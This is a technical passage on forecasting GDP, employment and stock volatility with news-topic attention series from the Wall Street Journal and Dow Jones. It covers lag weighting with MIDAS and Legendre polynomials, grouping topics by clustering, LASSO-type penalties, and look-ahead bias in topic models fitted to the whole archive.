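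To remove slow changes, Thorsrud fits a straight line to each topic series and keeps the deviations from it. This works for a topic that grows steadily because journalists' language is changing, but it works badly for a topic that jumps. If coverage of terrorism is flat for the first half of the period, rises by one percentage point overnight, and is flat again for the second half, the best-fitting line rises throughout. The detrended series then starts at 0.25 points, falls to −0.5 just before the jump, rises to 0.5 just after it, and falls to −0.25 by the end. It therefore contains two long declines in attention that never happened.

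Most studies also standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes coefficients comparable, so Bybee and colleagues can report that a rise of one standard deviation in attention to recession goes with a fall of 0.38 standard deviations in industrial production growth and 0.61 in employment growth. In an ordinary regression, standardising changes the units but not the forecasts. It does change the forecasts from the LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. A topic whose share varies by hundredths of a percentage point needs a very large coefficient to affect the forecast, so without standardising, the penalty would remove it almost regardless of how well it predicts. Ellingsen and colleagues standardise their predictors for this reason. A drawback is that standardising gives a topic whose tiny movements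 are nearly all estimation noise the same variance as one whose large movements reflect real changes in news coverage.

A further transformation separates what is new in a series from what a forecaster could have expected. Attention is persistent, so if recession dominates the news in March it probably will in April. The first-order autoregression that serves as a benchmark for forecasts can also describe an attention series:

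x_t = c + ρ·x_{t−1} + u_t

Here x_t is attention in month t, ρ measures persistence, and u_t is the AR(1) innovation, the part of this month's attention that last month's does not predict. Suppose average attention is 2%, ρ is 0.8, and attention rises from 2% to 4% and stays there. In the first month the equation predicts 2%, so the innovation is 2 points. In the second month it predicts 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%, so the innovation is only 0.4 points, although the newspaper covers recession just as much as in the first month.

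Whether the level or the innovation is the better predictor depends on the outcome. Bybee and colleagues use innovations to explain monthly stock returns, because returns have almost no correlation from one month to the next and a persistent series cannot match them. They use levels for industrial production and employment growth. For industry stock volatility, they use innovations in both volatility and news, but report that volatility levels give largely the same results.

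### The unfinished month

A forecaster working on 10 November has only ten days of November's news, and an average over those days is noisier than a full-month average. If the daily noise is independent, an average over 7 working days has a standard error about 1.7 times that of an average over 21. The first ten days also contain an unusually large share of labour-market news, because the US employment report normally comes out on the first Friday of the month. An average over the latest 30 days, from 12 October to 10 November, avoids both problems, though it responds more slowly to a sudden change.

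The American studies mostly forecast at the end of the month, which avoids the problem of partial months. Adämmer and colleagues estimate December's employment at the end of December, using all of December's news but macroeconomic figures only up to November. Their results show how much a complete month of news improves the estimate, but not how much of that improvement is available by the tenth of the month.

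For a quarterly outcome, whole months can be missing too. At the end of October, a model that uses news from October, November and December has only October's. Ellingsen and colleagues fill each gap with the series' average up to that date, acknowledging that better methods exist but take more computation. When a topic is persistent, this discards information. If attention to recession in October is two standard deviations above its mean and its monthly persistence ρ is 0.8, the best guesses for November and December are 1.6 and 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Filling in the average sets both deviations to zero, so forecasts early in the quarter probably understate the signal in the news already published.

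Babii and colleagues instead move the window of news, so that one month before a quarter ends, it covers the quarter's first two months and the last month of the previous quarter. They don't need to fill in missing months because they estimate a separate regression for each forecast date, with coefficients fitted to the months available.

### From months to quarters

The simplest way to relate monthly attention to quarterly growth is to average the three months. With y_q for growth in quarter q and x_1, x_2 and x_3 for attention in its latest, middle and earliest month,

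y_q = a + b · (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3 + e_q

Averaging a topic's monthly shares over the quarter requires only one slope coefficient per topic, but it ignores the order of the months. If recession's share of attention rises from 1% to 2% to 6%, the average is 3%, the same as if it falls from 6% to 2% to 1%, although the rise suggests a coming downturn and the fall suggests one that is passing.

Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regressions keep the months separate. In the unrestricted version, which Ellingsen and colleagues use, every monthly value has its own coefficient:

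y_{q+h} = a + β_1·x_1 + β_2·x_2 + … + β_m·x_m + e_{q+h}

Here h is the number of quarters ahead, x_1 is the latest month and m is the number of monthly lags. The plain average is the special case in which m is 3 and all three coefficients are equal. Unrestricted MIDAS can represent any pattern over time, but six lags of 80 topics require 480 coefficients. The study's first test forecast uses 44 quarters of data, from 1985 to 1995. Ordinary regression is impossible with more coefficients than observations, so the study combines MIDAS with methods designed for many predictors, including the LASSO. Extending the window to twelve lags did not change the main conclusions.

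Another approach is to assume that the coefficients follow a smooth curve. Babii and colleagues write the contribution of one series to the forecast as

(1/m) · [ω(0)·x_1 + ω(1/m)·x_2 + … + ω((m−1)/m)·x_m]

where ω(u) is a weight that depends on how far back the month lies, from u = 0 for the latest month towards u = 1 for the oldest. They build the curve from a few fixed shapes:

ω(u) = b_0·P_0(u) + b_1·P_1(u) + b_2·P_2(u) + b_3·P_3(u)

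The shapes are Legendre polynomials, shifted to run from 0 to 1:

P_0(u) = 1

P_1(u) = 2u − 1

P_2(u) = 6u² − 6u + 1

P_3(u) = 20u³ − 30u² + 12u − 1

The first Legendre polynomial is flat, the second is a sloped straight line, the third bends once and the fourth bends twice. Combinations of the powers 1, u, u² and u³ could produce the same curves, but the shapes of these powers are so similar that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. Legendre polynomials are orthogonal, which means they do not overlap in this way over the interval.

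Estimation is no harder than before. The forecaster multiplies the monthly values by P_0 and averages them, does the same with P_1, P_2 and P_3, and uses the four averages as predictors in a linear regression. The first predictor is the plain average of the months, and the second mainly compares older months with recent ones.

Babii and colleagues apply cubic polynomials to twelve monthly lags of each conventional macroeconomic series. A cubic has four coefficients, b_0 to b_3, so each series needs 4 coefficients instead of 12, and their 34 macroeconomic series need 136 instead of 408. But the weights must change smoothly from month to month, so the model cannot put weight only on the value from five months ago.

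For each news series they use polynomials of degree two on three monthly lags. That makes three coefficients for three lags, which saves nothing. The polynomials have these values in the three months:

| | Latest month (u = 0) | One month earlier (u = 1/3) | Two months earlier (u = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P_1 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| P_2 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Any three weights can be written as a combination of these rows. For example, setting b_0 = 0.75, b_1 = 0 and b_2 = 2.25 gives weights of 3, 0 and 0, which leave only the latest month, x_1, after division by m = 3. An ordinary regression on the three polynomial terms would therefore give exactly the same forecasts as one on the three months.

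Rewriting the monthly coefficients as a polynomial can still make a difference once there is a penalty. A LASSO on the monthly coefficients tends to drop individual months, while a LASSO on the polynomial coefficients tends to drop the slope and the bend, which leaves the plain average. Babii and colleagues use the sparse-group LASSO, which can also drop a topic with all its terms. For their monthly news series, the polynomial changes how the penalty simplifies the model but does not reduce the number of coefficients. The reduction would be large with daily news. A quarter has about 63 working days, so 180 topics would require 11,340 unrestricted daily coefficients, or 720 with polynomials of degree three.

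### Keeping the news daily

Thorsrud builds daily series instead of monthly averages. He combines each day's articles from *Dagens Næringsliv* into one long document and estimates its topic shares with the topic model. This is roughly the same as weighting the day's articles by word count. He then gives each series a sign according to the tone of the coverage and removes some of the noise with a moving average over past days, updated daily.

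A dynamic factor model, which is one kind of state-space model, relates these series to GDP through a single common factor, f_d. For topic series i on day d,

x_{i,d} = λ_{i,d}·f_d + e_{i,d}

The loading λ_{i,d} measures how strongly the topic is related to the economy on day d. It can change over time and becomes exactly zero when the relation is too weak. The factor depends on its values over the previous ten days.

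GDP growth enters as a daily variable, g_d, that nobody observes. The model adds it up over the quarter with a running total:

C_d = r_d·C_{d−1} + g_d

The switch r_d is 0 on the first day of a quarter and 1 on all other days. If a quarter had three days, with growth of 0.1%, 0.3% and −0.2%, the running total C_d would be 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, and it would restart on the first day of the next quarter. The model compares the official growth figure with C_d on the quarter's last day and treats the official figure as missing on every other day. The sum is a simplification, because official quarterly growth is the change in average output from one quarter to the next, so it also depends on growth during the earlier quarter.

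This design needs no rule for unfinished months, because each new edition of the newspaper updates the estimate of the factor. But it takes a lot of computation, so Thorsrud used only 20 of the 80 topics. Re-estimating the whole model took hours or days. For the test forecasts, Thorsrud therefore kept most parameters fixed at their 2003 values and updated only the factor and the loadings, which took minutes.

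### How much does averaging lose?

Averaging discards the timing of news within the period. If a financial crisis breaks out in the middle of September and its share of coverage jumps from 1% to 5% and stays there, the September average is 3%, but a forecaster with daily data knows on the 30th that the share is now 5%. However, averaging also removes noise, and a model that allows for timing has to estimate more coefficients from the same few quarters, so whether using the timing improves forecasts has to be tested.

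The most detailed evidence comes from simulations by Babii and colleagues, who generated data in which a quarterly outcome depends on its own past and on twelve monthly lags of three predictors, with smooth weights. They added seven irrelevant predictors, estimated several models, and repeated this 5,000 times for each sample size. The table gives mean squared forecast errors in their baseline case. The random part of the outcome has a variance of 1, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1.

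| Quarters of data | Plain average | Latest month only | Unrestricted lags, LASSO | Legendre weights, LASSO | Legendre weights, sparse-group LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.17 |

The plain average beats unrestricted lags at sample sizes of 100 and 200 quarters, and American news archives provide roughly 130 to 140. The unrestricted model could in principle recover the true weights, but it has twelve coefficients per predictor and too little data to estimate them. At 100 quarters, the plain average also beats Legendre weights with an ordinary LASSO. Smooth weights with the sparse-group penalty do best at every sample size.

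These figures reflect both the effect of averaging and the lack of a penalty in the plain-average model. That model estimates about 16 coefficients by ordinary regression, which noticeably raises its error in small samples. A rough correction for this leaves a squared error of about 1.2 at both 100 and 200 quarters, which suggests that averaging itself raises the squared error by about a fifth, or the RMSE by about a tenth.

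How much accuracy is lost by averaging depends on how the predictors behave. When Babii and colleagues raised the monthly persistence of the predictors from 0.2 to 0.7, unrestricted lags became more accurate than the plain average at 200 quarters, with an error of 1.34 against 1.56. Extreme values had a smaller effect. With predictors prone to large jumps, the plain average still had the lower error at 200 quarters, 1.41 against 1.49. Both cases are relevant to news. Bybee and colleagues found that almost all their topics are strongly persistent, and Ellingsen and colleagues found news series far more prone to outliers than the FRED-MD series, though less persistent.

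Unlike news, however, the simulated series have no election cycle and no topics that lie dormant for fifteen years. Their true weights are also smooth, which favours polynomials. The simulations compare months with longer averages and don't cover days within a month.

Babii and colleagues nowcast US GDP with macroeconomic, financial and news series. One month before the quarter's end, their relative RMSE was 0.67 with Legendre weights and the sparse-group LASSO, against 1.04 with unrestricted lags and an ordinary LASSO. Because the two models differ in both the penalty and the lag weights, the gap cannot be attributed to the treatment of lags alone. For the news series, the Legendre polynomials did not reduce the number of lag coefficients.

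The error of Thorsrud's Norwegian nowcast fell by about 16% as daily news accumulated between 80 days before the end of the quarter and 30 days after it. The largest improvement came early in the quarter, before the release of the previous quarter's GDP. This is evidence that fresh news is useful, but monthly averages updated at each month-end might have captured most of the same gain. Ellingsen and colleagues had daily shares but used monthly news data to match FRED-MD. None of the studies cited here runs the same model on both daily news and monthly averages, so the loss from monthly averaging has not been measured for attention series.

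## How are topics grouped into categories, and does grouping help?

A topic model produces too many series for the available economic data. The *Wall Street Journal* topics comprise 180 monthly series covering 402 months. Even if all of them were pure noise, an ordinary regression on them would appear to explain about 45% of the variation in monthly employment growth, because so many coefficients can fit the past by chance. The problem is worse with quarterly data. Babii and colleagues use 76 of the 180 series and estimate each GDP nowcast on 60 quarters, so they have fewer observations than topics even before counting lags.

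Grouping the 180 topics into 23 categories would cut the spurious share to less than 6% in the monthly data, but only to about 37% with 60 quarters of data. Categories may also be more stable than topics. Separate runs of the topic model may divide recession coverage differently, but if the resulting topics fall in the same category, its total changes little. Grouping is risky because topics with similar words can have different implications for the economy.

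### Building categories from word lists

Bybee and colleagues and Ellingsen and colleagues both use hierarchical agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every topic in a cluster of its own, joins the two most similar clusters, and repeats until only one is left. Similarity depends on the topics' word probabilities. With φ_{k,v} for the probability of term v under topic k, the usual squared distance between topics j and k is

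d²(j,k) = (φ_{j,1} − φ_{k,1})² + (φ_{j,2} − φ_{k,2})² + … + (φ_{j,V} − φ_{k,V})²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Once clusters contain several topics, the method also needs a distance between clusters. *Causal Links Between US Economic Sectors* (2009), which applies clustering to stretches of stock-market data, describes single linkage, which takes the distance between the two closest members. The two news projects cite a 2014 paper by Fionn Murtagh and Pierre Legendre on Ward's method, which joins the clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B topics, the added spread is

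cost(A,B) = [n_A·n_B / (n_A + n_B)] × (squared distance between the centres of A and B)

The centre of a cluster is the average of its topics' word probabilities. Here is an invented case with four topics and a vocabulary of three words:

| Topic | "loan" | "bank" | "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Savings and loans | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Software | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
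| Phone companies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

1. Mortgages and savings and loans are closest, with a squared distance of 0.02. Joining them costs ½ × 0.02 = 0.01.
2. The centre of this lending cluster is (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). Adding phone companies to it would cost 0.30, while joining software and phone companies costs only 0.03, so the method joins those two.
3. The only merger left, of the lending cluster with the technology cluster, costs 0.62.

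These mergers form a tree, or dendrogram. Cutting it before the last merger, which joins two dissimilar groups, gives two categories. Trees built from real data rarely have such an obvious place to cut. Ellingsen and colleagues sorted their 80 Dow Jones topics into 20 subgroups, and write that they chose both the cutoff and the names subjectively. Korea, China and trade, for instance, share a subgroup.

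The tree for the *Journal* first divides into "economy" and "politics and culture", and lower branches include "financial intermediaries" and "national politics". The finest level of grouping has 23 metatopics, each made up of topics that use similar words. The "banks" metatopic contains savings and loans, nonperforming loans, credit ratings, financial crisis, bank loans and mortgages. Other metatopics include "technology", "oil and mining", "courts" and "entertainment".

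Bybee and colleagues regard a sensible hierarchy as a check that the topics themselves make sense. Most of their hierarchy is sensible, but categories such as "science/language" and "trans/defense/local" seem to group topics that didn't fit elsewhere. One possible reason is that the clustering uses raw word probabilities, so squared distances depend mostly on each topic's most frequent words, many of which are common to dozens of topics.

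Clustering also uses no economic data, which is a more basic limitation for forecasting. It groups topics because their articles use the same words, whether or not their attention series move together or have the same relation to GDP. For example, the eight topics in the "economic growth" metatopic include both "recession" and "optimism" (Gao, Liu and Peng, 2026, *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection*).

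### Adding up the topics

The simplest way to use a category is to add up its topics' shares of the text. The sum still measures news attention, such as the share of text about banks, and it needs one coefficient instead of six for the separate topics. But that coefficient applies to every topic in the category, so a percentage point of mortgage coverage has the same effect on the forecast as a percentage point of credit-rating coverage.

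If mortgage coverage rises from 1% to 3% of the news while savings-and-loan coverage falls from 4% to 2%, the total for the "banks" metatopic does not change. Bybee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the *Journal*, where attention to banks stayed fairly stable over three decades while its focus shifted from savings and loans in the 1980s to mortgages in the mid-2000s and then to financial crisis. Attention to technology was also stable, as coverage moved from mainframe and desktop computers to software, and then to mobile devices and the internet. Much of the movement in the news therefore takes place within metatopics and does not show up in their totals.

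The problem is worse when topics in one category point in opposite directions. In Bybee and colleagues' regression of monthly stock returns, an unexpected rise of one standard deviation in attention to "recession" goes with returns that are 0.35 standard deviations lower. The same rise in attention to "record high" goes with returns that are 0.12 standard deviations higher, though the evidence that this effect differs from zero is weak. Both topics belong to "economic growth", so they would partly cancel in a summed series.

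Summing topics can still help when one topic replaces another as a predictor of output. Data up to 2006 include the savings-and-loan failures but no mortgage crisis like the one that followed. A model estimated on those data with a separate coefficient for each topic would reveal little about how heavy mortgage coverage relates to output. A single coefficient on a "banks" total would have applied the relationship from the earlier episode to the later one. This works only if the total rose in both episodes, and there is some reason to doubt that it did, because the total was stable in the *Journal*.

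### Extracting a common factor

A factor gives each topic its own weight. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights so that the combined series varies as much as possible. If two standardised series move in opposite directions, their weights have opposite signs. The component would therefore capture the shift in attention between "mortgages" and "savings and loans" that a sum misses.

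Factors work well on conventional data because many of those series move together. When the economy slows, employment falls in construction, manufacturing and retail at once. But in a news category with a stable total, one topic can rise only if others fall. If the total for the six banking topics were exactly constant and all six were equally variable, the average correlation between them would be −0.2. A factor could then capture only contrasts between topics, because they would have no common rise and fall. PCA would find the largest contrast, which might not predict anything.

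Researchers have instead extracted factors from all subjects together. Ellingsen and colleagues use three principal components because they found that fixing the number at three gave better forecasts than choosing it by a statistical criterion. *Macroeconomic forecasting with statistically validated knowledge graphs* (2021) starts from more than a thousand themes in GDELT, a database that tags news articles from around the world. For each month, it builds a network of themes and measures how central each theme is. It then reduces these measures to five components by partial least squares, which finds combinations that vary with the outcome, not just those that vary most. The study also sorts the themes into 22 categories, but only to interpret the components. "Disease" and "economic" themes contributed most to them.

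### Admitting only chosen categories

A forecaster can also use categories as a filter, keeping the topics separate but admitting only those from categories that seem relevant. This is what Gao and colleagues do. From the 180 *Journal* topics they take "recession", then add the seven other topics in the "economic growth" metatopic, then fifteen from "financial markets". (The text of the paper gives the number as fifteen, but its list names thirteen, as many as Bybee and colleagues show in that metatopic.)

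The study predicts the volatility of share prices in 37 US industries, not GDP or employment. Volatility here is the standard deviation of an industry's daily returns within a month, and the data cover the full period of the *Journal* topics. The method is local projection, which estimates a separate regression for each horizon instead of deriving long-run effects from a single model:

z_{t+h} = A_1·z_t + A_2·z_{t−1} + A_3·z_{t−2} + u_{t+h}

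Here z_t contains all the volatility and news series in month t, h is the number of months ahead, and each A is a table of coefficients. Each equation has 114 coefficients when recession is the only topic and 180 when all the admitted topics are included. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the equations with a LASSO, then correct the estimates for the bias that its penalty introduces. The table shows the response of volatility, in standard deviations, one month after attention to recession rises by one standard deviation. Standard errors are in brackets.

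| Topics admitted | Retail | Finance, insurance and real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Recession only | 0.235 (0.070) | 0.183 (0.072) |
| Plus other growth topics | 0.185 (0.064) | 0.167 (0.077) |
| Plus financial-market topics | 0.235 (0.141) | 0.162 (0.116) |

Adding the financial-market topics barely changes the size of the recession effect, but it makes the estimates much less precise. Neither response in the last row is statistically different from zero at the 5% level. Across industries, the effect of recession news is weak after six months and negligible after two years.

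Summing the other growth topics into a single "economic growth" series would also have combined opposing effects. Coverage of European sovereign debt raises volatility in most industries, while coverage of the Federal Reserve lowers it. Gao and colleagues suggest that news about the Fed reduces uncertainty because investors learn from it where policy is going.

These are estimates of how volatility responds within the sample. Gao and colleagues do not test whether any of the three sets of topics gives better forecasts, so the study cannot show which set a forecaster should use. A filter also risks excluding useful topics that do not look economic. When Bybee and colleagues used a LASSO to select five of the 180 topics to explain employment growth, the selection included "rail/trucking/shipping" as well as "recession". Ellingsen and colleagues found health care among the ten most important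 predictors of consumption. Neither transport nor health care falls under growth or financial markets.

### Penalising coefficients jointly

Penalised regression allows a forecaster to keep every topic and let the data decide which ones matter. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

average squared error + 2λ·Ω(b)

where Ω(b) is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, and λ sets its strength. Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation. Three versions of the penalty are relevant here.

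- **LASSO:** Ω(b) = |b_1| + |b_2| + … + |b_p|. This penalty treats every coefficient separately and sets many of them to zero.
- **Group LASSO:** Ω(b) = ‖b_1‖ + ‖b_2‖ + … + ‖b_G‖. Each b_g is now the list of coefficients in group g, and ‖b_g‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. A group enters or leaves the model as a whole.
- **Sparse-group LASSO:** Ω(b) = α × (LASSO penalty) + (1 − α) × (group LASSO penalty), with α between 0 and 1. This penalty can drop whole groups and also single coefficients within a group that stays.

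Suppose there are two groups of two topics each, "banks" (mortgages, savings and loans) and "oil" (oil market, oil drilling). For simplicity, the four series are standardised and uncorrelated, with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The LASSO moves each ordinary regression coefficient 0.2 closer to zero and sets any coefficient smaller than 0.2 in absolute value to zero. The group LASSO uses the length of each group's coefficient vector. It multiplies all the coefficients in the group by 1 − 0.2/length, or drops the group if the length is below 0.2. The sparse-group LASSO applies the LASSO step and then the group step, using 0.1 instead of 0.2 in each.

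| Topic | Ordinary regression | LASSO | Group LASSO | Sparse-group LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Savings and loans | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Oil market | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Oil drilling | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The LASSO drops both oil topics because each coefficient is just too small. The group LASSO keeps both because their combined length is 0.27. But it also keeps savings and loans, which contributes almost nothing, because the mortgages coefficient is large enough to keep the whole banking group. The sparse-group LASSO keeps the oil topics and drops savings and loans. None of these penalties requires coefficients in a group to have the same sign, so recession and optimism could share a group and still push the forecast in opposite directions. They could not if a forecaster summed them first, because both would then have the same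 coefficient.

In the best-known applications to news, however, each group consists of the lags of one series rather than a category of topics. Bybee and colleagues use a group LASSO with 183 groups to predict share prices, the federal funds rate, employment and industrial production. There is one group for each topic and one each for policy uncertainty, expected stock-market volatility and consumer sentiment. Each group contains 12 coefficients, for three monthly lags in each of four equations. At the penalty that cross-validation selects, "recession" is the only news topic left in the model. With a lighter penalty, "mortgages" and "credit ratings" also enter, but as separate groups, although both belong to the "banks" metatopic.

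Babii and colleagues define groups in the same way for the sparse-group LASSO, with each group holding the coefficients on one series' Legendre weights. They mention that a group could combine several series, but do not try it. Their results are therefore evidence for treating the lags of a series together, but do not show whether topics such as mortgages and bank loans should enter a model together.

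### The missing comparison

No study appears to have directly compared categories with individual topics as macroeconomic predictors. Such a comparison would forecast the same outcome over the same period, once with individual topics and once with category totals, factors or penalties. The *Journal* and Dow Jones projects use categories to describe the news and interpret results, but their forecasting models use single topics or factors drawn from all topics.

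The closest evidence on whether grouping helps is the Dow Jones study's check with 40 topics instead of 80. The coarser topics did little harm but brought no gain. The check doesn't test grouping directly, because a model with 40 topics reassigns every word instead of merging the 80 topics in pairs.

Ellingsen and colleagues also report how important each subgroup is for predicting consumption. Personal finance and the bond market are the most important single topics, but topics on health, petroleum and automobiles matter about as much when importance is averaged by subgroup. The measure comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A predictor's importance is how much the forest's errors grow when that predictor's values are shuffled. If two topics carry similar information, shuffling one has a limited effect because the forest can still use the other.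 Shuffling all the topics in a subgroup at once would measure how much the whole category contributes to the predictions.

A fair test of categories would also compare the 23 metatopics with 23 random groups of topics, because replacing 180 series with 23 reduces overfitting however the topics are grouped. If the random groups forecast as well, the benefit would come from having fewer coefficients, not from joining topics with similar words.

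### A few strong topics or many weak ones?

The choice of method depends on how useful information about the economy is spread across the news. A sparse model assumes that a few predictors contain nearly all of it, and sets the other coefficients to zero. A dense model spreads weight over many predictors that are each only slightly informative. PCA is dense because each component draws on every series. Ridge regression is also dense because it penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks all of them without removing any. In the example with four topics, a ridge penalty strong enough to halve the coefficients would leave 0.25 on mortgages, 0.025 on savings and loans, and 0.095 on each oil topic.

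In several studies, only a few news series appear to matter. Cross-validation left Bybee and colleagues with one topic out of 180. In the nowcasts of Babii and colleagues, the sparse-group LASSO selected few news series and chose macroeconomic series more often. In Ellingsen and colleagues' LASSO, only about 5% of the news predictors had nonzero coefficients on average. Sparse selection can also identify a plausible subject. When Bybee and colleagues used a LASSO to explain the cost of insuring euro-area government debt against default, the only clearly significant topic was "European sovereign debt", even though coverage of the financial crisis and of mortgages followed a similar path. However, the insurance-cost series contains little more than one crisis.

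A LASSO produces a sparse model whether or not the true relationship is sparse. Bybee and colleagues chose the number of topics in their five-topic regressions to keep the results readable. When several topics carry nearly the same information, a LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a few more months of data can change which one it keeps.

The selections in the Dow Jones study are unstable. A news predictor of consumption had about a 1% chance of staying in the model for 15 quarters in a row, less than a third of the chance for a conventional predictor. Ellingsen and colleagues attribute the instability to the nature of news, since a topic matters while a story is running and then fades. Arbitrary choices among similar topics would produce the same pattern, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

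In forecast comparisons, dense methods do slightly better than sparse ones when everything else is equal. Babii and colleagues applied ridge, PCA and an ordinary LASSO to the same set of macroeconomic, financial and news series. One month before the end of the quarter, ridge had a relative RMSE of 0.94, PCA 1.03 and the LASSO 1.04, and both dense methods also beat the LASSO at the other two horizons. The sparse-group LASSO beat all three, but it also treats lags differently, so its advantage is weak evidence for sparsity. For the Dow Jones topics, a random forest was the best news-based method in 85% of cases. Because a random forest draws on many predictors, this suggests that the useful information is spread across many of them, but the advantage may also come from nonlinear relations that the LASSO and PCA cannot capture.

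A forecaster does not have to choose one or the other. Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, combine them in a single equation:

y = Wδ + Fγ + e

W contains the individual series, and F contains a few factors that PCA extracts from the macroeconomic series. The sparse-group LASSO penalises δ, the coefficients on W, but not γ, the coefficients on F. The factors therefore always stay in the model, and an individual series enters only if it adds predictive information. In simulations with 100 quarters of data and signals from both the factors and individual series, the mean squared error was 1.50 with factors alone, 1.20 with the sparse model alone and 0.90 with both. In nowcasts of US GDP, the factors added little in calm periods but improved accuracy during the pandemic.

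Beyhum and Striaukas used 76 monthly macroeconomic series and 36 weekly financial ones, but no news. Their design would suit news attention, because the selections by Babii and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread widely across macroeconomic series but concentrated in a few news topics. Factors could represent the general state of the economy, and a topic would be kept only if it helped predict what the factors miss.

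## How can a test of news predictors avoid using the future?

The evidence on sparse and dense methods, like most evidence on news, comes from simulated forecasts. A simulated forecast for 2003 should use only information available in 2003. Using later information causes look-ahead bias, which overstates the forecast's accuracy. Researchers usually guard against this bias by re-estimating their regressions at each forecast date using only past data. This is not enough if the topic shares in those regressions come from a single model fitted to the whole archive.

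### How later language enters earlier series

The Gibbs sampler assigns each word in a 2003 article to a topic based partly on how common that word is under the topic across the whole archive. If the archive runs to 2017, articles from 2008 therefore affect the 2003 article's topic shares.

In the 2020 draft of the *Journal* study, Bybee and colleagues list "relief program", "trouble asset" and "stress test" among the leading terms of the "financial crisis" topic. The first two come from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress created in October 2008. The list also includes ordinary terms such as "financial system", which appear in older articles. Suppose "financial system" has a probability of 0.5% under this topic, mostly because of articles written after 2007, and 0.05% under "bank loans". In a 2003 article, the sampler currently assigns 20 other terms to bank loans and 4 to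 financial crisis. With α = 1, the weights are 21 × 0.0005 = 0.0105 for bank loans and 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 for financial crisis. If we ignore other topics, the sampler assigns "financial system" to financial crisis with a probability of 70%.

The same draft shows how such a series can mislead. Bybee and colleagues relate the topics to the swap spread, the gap between five-year interest rates on swaps and on Treasury bonds, which widens when financial firms are under strain. In regressions over windows of 1,000 days, "mortgages" and "financial crisis" become important in 2003, four years before the crisis began. Nobody could have computed the series in 2003, so this apparent early warning was not available then. A model fitted to articles up to that year would probably have divided the same coverage among topics such as bank loans, savings and loans, and Southeast Asia.

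The topic model uses no economic outcomes, so information about the future leaks in indirectly, through the subjects that newspapers later covered heavily and the words they used for them. This affects some topics much less than others. For example, the leading terms of the "recession" topic include "economic downturn", "steep drop" and "weak economy", which were ordinary business English in 1990, so a model fitted only to the 1980s and 1990s would probably have found a similar topic.

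### Frozen, re-estimated and online topics

The simplest remedy is to fit the topics to a training period and then freeze them. For each later article, the sampler estimates only the topic shares, using the weight

(n_{t,k} + α) × φ_{k,v}

where φ_{k,v} is the term's probability from the training period and no new article can change it. This requires a single fit, and each series keeps its meaning. Adämmer and colleagues took this approach, and by the end of their test the topics were 22 years old. A later cutoff gives fresher topics but a shorter test. With the *Journal* archive, a cutoff at the end of 2000 leaves two US recessions for testing, while a cutoff at the end of 2007 leaves one, which had already begun.

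Alternatively, a researcher can refit the topics at each forecast date, using either all articles so far or a rolling sample such as the latest fifteen years. Annual refits for 2002 to 2017 would take 16 estimations instead of one. The order of the topics would be arbitrary in each refit, but this does not matter if the researcher also rebuilds the whole history of attention with the new topics and re-estimates the forecasting regression. A forecast made in 2010 can use topics estimated from articles up to 2010 to classify articles from 2003, because all of those articles were available when the forecast was made.

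A less obvious drawback of rebuilding the history is that the regression can give the news too much weight. Topics fitted in 2010 describe the 2008 crisis with hindsight, so their past attention series may follow that recession very closely. The next crisis will bring new words, and the same topics will track it less well. The excess weight makes the forecasts worse, but it does not make the test overstate their accuracy.

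To avoid this, the researcher can keep each month's shares as the model of that month produced them. She must then match topics between fits:

1. Keep the terms that both vocabularies contain, and rescale each topic's probabilities to add up to one.
2. Compute the squared distance between every old topic and every new one, as in clustering.
3. Pair the topics one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible.
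4. Compute both versions of each series for a few overlapping years, and check that they move together.

Matching fails when a topic splits. If "recession" makes up 2% of the news in the old fit, and the new fit splits it into "recession" with 1.2% and "layoffs" with 0.8%, the matched series falls by 40% although the newspaper's coverage has not changed. The overlap in step 4 would reveal the break, and adding the two new topics together would repair it.

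Online LDA, which Matthew Hoffman, David Blei and Francis Bach introduced in 2010, updates one model as articles arrive. After batch t,

new topic counts = (1 − ρ_t) × old topic counts + ρ_t × counts implied by the batch

with the batch's counts scaled up to the size of a full archive. The standard choice is ρ_t = (τ + t)^(−κ), where κ lies between 0.5 and 1. With monthly batches, τ = 1 and κ = 0.7, the latest month has a weight of 62% at the first update, but only 3.5% after ten years. The topics keep their numbers, so they need no matching, but they gradually become almost frozen. A constant ρ of 0.05 would keep them adaptable. However, after eight years without a recession, the articles from the last one would have less than 1% of their original weight, and the topic might have drifted to another subject. The standard version also needs a fixed vocabulary from the start.

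### What were the 2020 *Wall Street Journal* topics?

Babii and colleagues nowcast GDP for the 62 quarters from early 2002 to mid-2017. They write that the *Journal* topic models "involve rolling samples, avoiding look ahead biases when used in our nowcasts". But in the January 2020 draft of the paper they cite, Bybee and colleagues report topics "based on a single estimation using the full data sample", and the October 2021 version has the same wording. The 2020 draft does contain rolling estimates, but these are 1,000-day regressions on swap spreads that use the already estimated topics. These regressions may have caused the misunderstanding.

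The 2021 version offers the attention series for download, and the news data that Babii and colleagues use end in the same quarter as the *Journal* archive. Unless they used a different set of series, nearly all their nowcasts relied on topics defined partly by articles published later.

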